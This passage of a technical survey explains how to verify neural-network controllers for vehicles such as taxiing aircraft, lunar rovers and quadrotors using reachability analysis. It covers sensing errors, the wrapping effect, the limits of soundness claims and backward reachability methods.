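$$H = \min_{d,\,e}\; \nabla V \cdot f\big(x,\, \pi(x+e),\, d\big).$$

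This works because the controller is fixed. If the control still had to be chosen, the maximum in the usual Hamiltonian would make it depend on the true state, which isn't available to a real controller.

Suppose a car heading toward a wall at 10 m/s brakes fully once its sensor reads 12 m or less. With a perfect sensor, it stops 2 m from the wall. If the sensor can read up to 3 m too far, the car may start braking only 9 m from the wall and hit it at about 3 m/s.

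For a simple steering rule, one can find the worst error exactly. For a network, Lin and colleagues use a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a box of inputs. The bounds give the lowest and highest control the network could apply at $x$ under any allowed error, and the opponent may choose any control between them. Giving the opponent this range can only lower $H$, which lowers $V$ and enlarges the tube, so in the exact solution it cannot create a false-safe state. *GUARDIAN* (2026) combines the same kind of bounds with a discrete-time version of the equation to protect systems whose perception networks are under attack.

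Lin and colleagues first returned to the taxiing aircraft, replacing the camera and network with an error bound taken from the network's mistakes on a set of test images. An aircraft starting on the centreline stayed on the runway for 20 seconds under the worst errors within the bound, as long as the bound covered no more than 99.68 percent of the observed mistakes. Each tube took at most 2 seconds to compute, so they could try many steering rules. When the bound covered 99.7 percent of the mistakes, the original rule failed but others remained safe.

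Even with 99.68 percent coverage, about 6 percent of 20-second runs at one image a second would contain an error outside the bound if errors were independent. One such error need not cause a failure. But errors are not independent, because near the runway marking the network makes the same large error in one image after another.

The second test, based on a NASA concept for a lunar mission, used a rover that drives in the dark to save energy. Its position error can grow by 10 cm per second until it turns on its headlights, which resets the error to zero. Lin and colleagues compared a planner stored on a grid with a network trained to imitate it. Bounding the network's outputs on a four-variable grid of state and time took about 30 minutes, and solving the equation took 20 seconds. The network's tube was larger than the planner's, partly because the network imitates the planner imperfectly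 and partly because the verifier's bounds are loose.

They also simulated the planner 10,000 times from each grid state with random sensing errors. The estimated tube barely changed after the first tenth of the simulations, yet it missed many unsafe states. Random errors tend to cancel out, while worst-case errors keep pushing the rover in the same direction, so a stable simulation result is weak evidence about the worst case.

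Finally, they computed how long the rover could safely drive in the dark from each state, and used this to decide when to switch on the headlights. In the simulations they show, the rover then avoided collisions from starting states that had previously led to crashes.

### The wrapping effect

Most tools for verifying network controllers follow a set of states through time and store it as a simple shape, such as a box. The true set rarely has that shape, so the tool encloses it in a slightly larger one at each step, and the excess can build up. This is called the wrapping effect. For example, the smallest upright box around a square turned by 45° has twice the square's area. If the system turns the set by 45° at every step and the tool draws a new upright box around the turned one, the box's area doubles each time. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the box has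 256 times the square's area. A grid solver avoids the wrapping effect because it stores values at fixed points and never encloses a moving set.

Lin and colleagues compared RoVer-CoRe with NNV 2.0, a popular tool of this type, on a rover with three state variables, one round obstacle and a small network controller. Both methods allowed for the same sensing errors. The table gives the volume of each tube in m²·rad. Both tubes contain the obstacle, a disc of radius 1 m at every heading, which has a volume of 19.7. The last column excludes this volume.

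| Horizon (s) | RoVer-CoRe | NNV 2.0 | Ratio | Ratio without the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 | 4.1 |
| 1.0 | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 | 3.7 |
| 2.0 | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 | 3.8 |
| 2.5 | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 | 3.6 |

NNV's tubes were 1.9 to 3.2 times as large. The reported ratio grows mostly because the obstacle makes up a shrinking share of both tubes, since the ratio does not grow without the obstacle. Lin and colleagues instead attribute the growth to the wrapping effect. NNV's tube is much too large from the first half second onward.

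The comparison favours the grid in several ways. A grid can easily handle three variables, while tools like NNV are meant for systems too large for a grid. Such tools also work best from a small starting set, but here NNV had to work backward from the whole obstacle at every heading, which Lin and colleagues divided into 100 slices. At each step they enclosed the result in boxes, following NNV's documented procedure. Without the boxes, the ratio at one second fell from 2.38 to 2.04, but the number of shapes grew exponentially and longer horizons became impractical. RoVer-CoRe took about 27 seconds on a graphics card and NNV about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, so the times are not directly comparable.

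NNV's tube is designed to contain every unsafe state, whereas a grid solver's numerical error can wrongly add states to the tube or leave them out. A small part of RoVer-CoRe's advantage in volume could therefore come from unsafe states wrongly labeled safe.

### How far "sound" extends

A method is sound if every state it classifies as safe is safe. Lin and colleagues describe their analysis of the network controller as conservative but sound. The inequality for $H$ justifies this claim for an exact solution of the equation, but for the computed tube the claim depends on three further assumptions.

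The verifier's bounds cover the sensing errors around each grid point, not all the states in the surrounding cell. The dark rover's sensing error bound starts at zero, so at first the verifier bounds the network's output only at the grid points themselves. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure that a grid could easily miss. A network steered a robot away from an obstacle by giving a heading between 0 and $2\pi$, where both extremes mean "right". The correct output was just above 0 on one side of a line and just below $2\pi$ on the other. Because the network's output was continuous, it passed through $\pi$ in a thin strip between the two sides and sent the robot left, into the obstacle. If no grid point lies in the strip, the computation misses this command.

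One remedy is to enlarge the verifier's box by half a grid cell in each direction, so that neighbouring boxes leave no gaps. In the comparison with NNV, this would widen the allowed error by 10 to 31 percent, depending on the variable. This remedy is not available for the TaxiNet grid, whose points were 1.5 m apart along the runway, because X-Plane renders one image at a time and cannot bound the camera images across a cell.

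**Numerical error.** RoVer-CoRe uses hj_reachability, a grid solver whose errors have no guaranteed sign. Looser bounds on the network may absorb these errors, but the method does not check this. The cautious rounding rule for viability kernels guarantees the direction of the error. Combining it with bounds on the network over each cell would close both this gap and the previous one, but would make the tube larger.

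**Control at intervals.** The equation assumes that the controller reacts continuously, but a real one reads its sensors at intervals and holds its output in between. Suppose the car that brakes at a reading of 12 m has a perfect sensor. In the continuous analysis, it stops 2 m from the wall. But if it checks the sensor only once a second, it may read 12.1 m, coast another 10 m, and start braking 2.1 m from the wall, too late to avoid hitting it.

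*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (2026) directly handles the intervals between readings. At each reading, a verifier bounds the network's output over the current set of states. The method then encloses the system's motion until the next reading, with the control held constant.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, measured how the interval between control updates affects verification. They used a version of TaxiNet in which a second network generates simplified images, and divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. With one update per second, they could verify for 90 percent of the cells that an aircraft starting there stays on the runway. The share fell to 76 percent with ten updates per second and to zero with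 100. Faster updates normally improve control, so the aircraft had probably not become less safe. The analysis slightly overestimates the set of reachable states at every step, and more frequent updates require more steps.

To analyse continuous control, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin, which raised the verified share to 84 percent. They had estimated the margins from samples, so they used two verifiers to check them. The verifiers returned no result for about 80 percent of the cells, even when one of them had 12 hours. In a few other cells, they found errors about 5 percent larger than the margin. Widening the margins by 10 percent lowered the verified share only to 83 percent, but most cells remained unchecked, so the 84 percent is a promising estimate that has not yet been proved.

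### Stepping backward through a network

A grid becomes impractical beyond about five state variables, but set-based methods can handle more. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the network with linear upper and lower bounds on its output and applies the method to a system with 270 state variables. Its main method works forward from a set of initial states and gives a looser result in exchange for speed.

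A forward method can fail to certify a controller that is safe. In an example from Rober and colleagues, a robot starts in front of an obstacle and passes above or below it, depending on its exact position. The forward method draws a single box around all the robot's possible positions, and this box also covers the obstacle between the two routes, so the method cannot certify safety, while their backward method did so in 2 seconds.

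Many different inputs to a network can produce the same output. A ReLU unit, for example, returns zero for every negative input. Because a network therefore cannot simply be run in reverse, Rober and colleagues use tools that run it only forward to search for the backprojection set, the states that the network sends into a target in one step. In a one-variable example, the next state is $x+u$, the control lies between $-1$ and 1, the target is $[0,1]$, and the network computes $u = x/2$.

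1. Ignore the network and find every state from which *some* allowed control reaches the target. This gives $[-1,2]$.
2. Bound the network's output over that region. Suppose the verifier can show only that $u$ is within 0.25 of $x/2$.
3. Find the lowest and highest states from which a control within those bounds reaches the target. This gives $[-0.17, 0.83]$.

The true backprojection set is $[0, 0.67]$, so the computed set is about 1.5 times as wide, but it contains the whole true set. *DRIP* (2022) repeats steps 2 and 3 with the result as the new region, since a verifier usually gives tighter bounds over a smaller region. To go further back in time, one uses the computed set as the next target.

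The region in step 1 contains every state from which at least one control fails. It is easy to confuse with the best-control tube, which contains only the states from which even the best control fails. For the car at 10 m/s and a ten-second horizon, the best control fails within 10 m of the wall and the half-strength controller within 20 m. The region in step 1 extends to 100 m, because not braking at all fails from anywhere within that distance.

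With several variables, the method encloses each result in a box, so the wrapping effect returns. On a two-variable test, Rober and colleagues' fastest methods ended with boxes about 6 and 25 times as large as the smallest possible box. A slower method reduced this to 4 times. They also verified a six-variable quadrotor in 28 seconds. This case was easy because the model was linear and the controller pushed the quadrotor away from the obstacle so strongly that the set computed in the first backward step lay inside the obstacle, which made further steps unnecessary.

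In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) enclose nonlinear dynamics between piecewise linear bounds and search for the extreme states with a mixed-integer solver. They report large improvements over earlier backward methods on benchmarks with up to six variables, although the earlier tools needed coarser settings to finish on the six-variable system. Each backward computation covered only five time steps, so they work forward for at least three-quarters of the horizon and backward for the rest. The system is safe if the forward sets avoid the failure set and the last forward set also avoids the backward sets.

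These backward methods bound the network over whole regions, so they have no gaps between grid points. But they advance in discrete steps and check for failure only at the end of each one. Rober and colleagues' ground robot moves up to one metre per step along each axis, so it could cut across the corner of an obstacle between two checks.

### Uncertainty that changes along the way

RoVer-CoRe needs a bound on the sensing error in advance, but a real estimator's uncertainty changes as the vehicle moves. Paudel and Borquez account for this change when computing the tube. They fix the estimator and leave the control free, so the result is a safety filter instead of a check on an existing controller. The state consists of the estimate and its covariance, which describes the size and direction of the likely error. The opponent chooses how far each new measurement departs from the estimator's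 prediction, up to $\kappa$ standard deviations. They also expand the failure set by $\kappa$ times the largest standard deviation of the position.

With $\kappa = 3$ and a two-dimensional position, the vehicle is outside the failure set with a probability of at least 98.9 percent at any given moment, assuming the estimator's errors follow a normal distribution with the stated covariance. This bound applies to each moment separately, not to the whole journey. If the errors at 100 moments were independent and each probability were exactly 98.9 percent, the vehicle would avoid failure at all of them only about a third of the time.

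In a noisy version of Air3D, an ordinary filter that treated the estimate as exact hardly helped. Collisions occurred in 24 to 30 percent of runs, compared with 25 to 31 percent without a filter. The new filter reduced this to between 0.1 and 2.5 percent, but it intervened in more than 90 percent of runs. A simpler alternative is to add a fixed margin for the largest expected uncertainty. In a test where a car drove away from the beacon that gave its position, both methods prevented every collision in 2,000 runs. The fixed margin intervened 49 percent of the time and the new filter 29 percent, because the new filter intervened only after the uncertainty had grown.

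The extra variables raise the problems to six and nine dimensions, so Paudel and Borquez learned the tubes with DeepReach. They could compare the learned tubes with a grid solution only on a slice of Air3D that reduces to four variables, where the overlap was 0.92 to 0.95.
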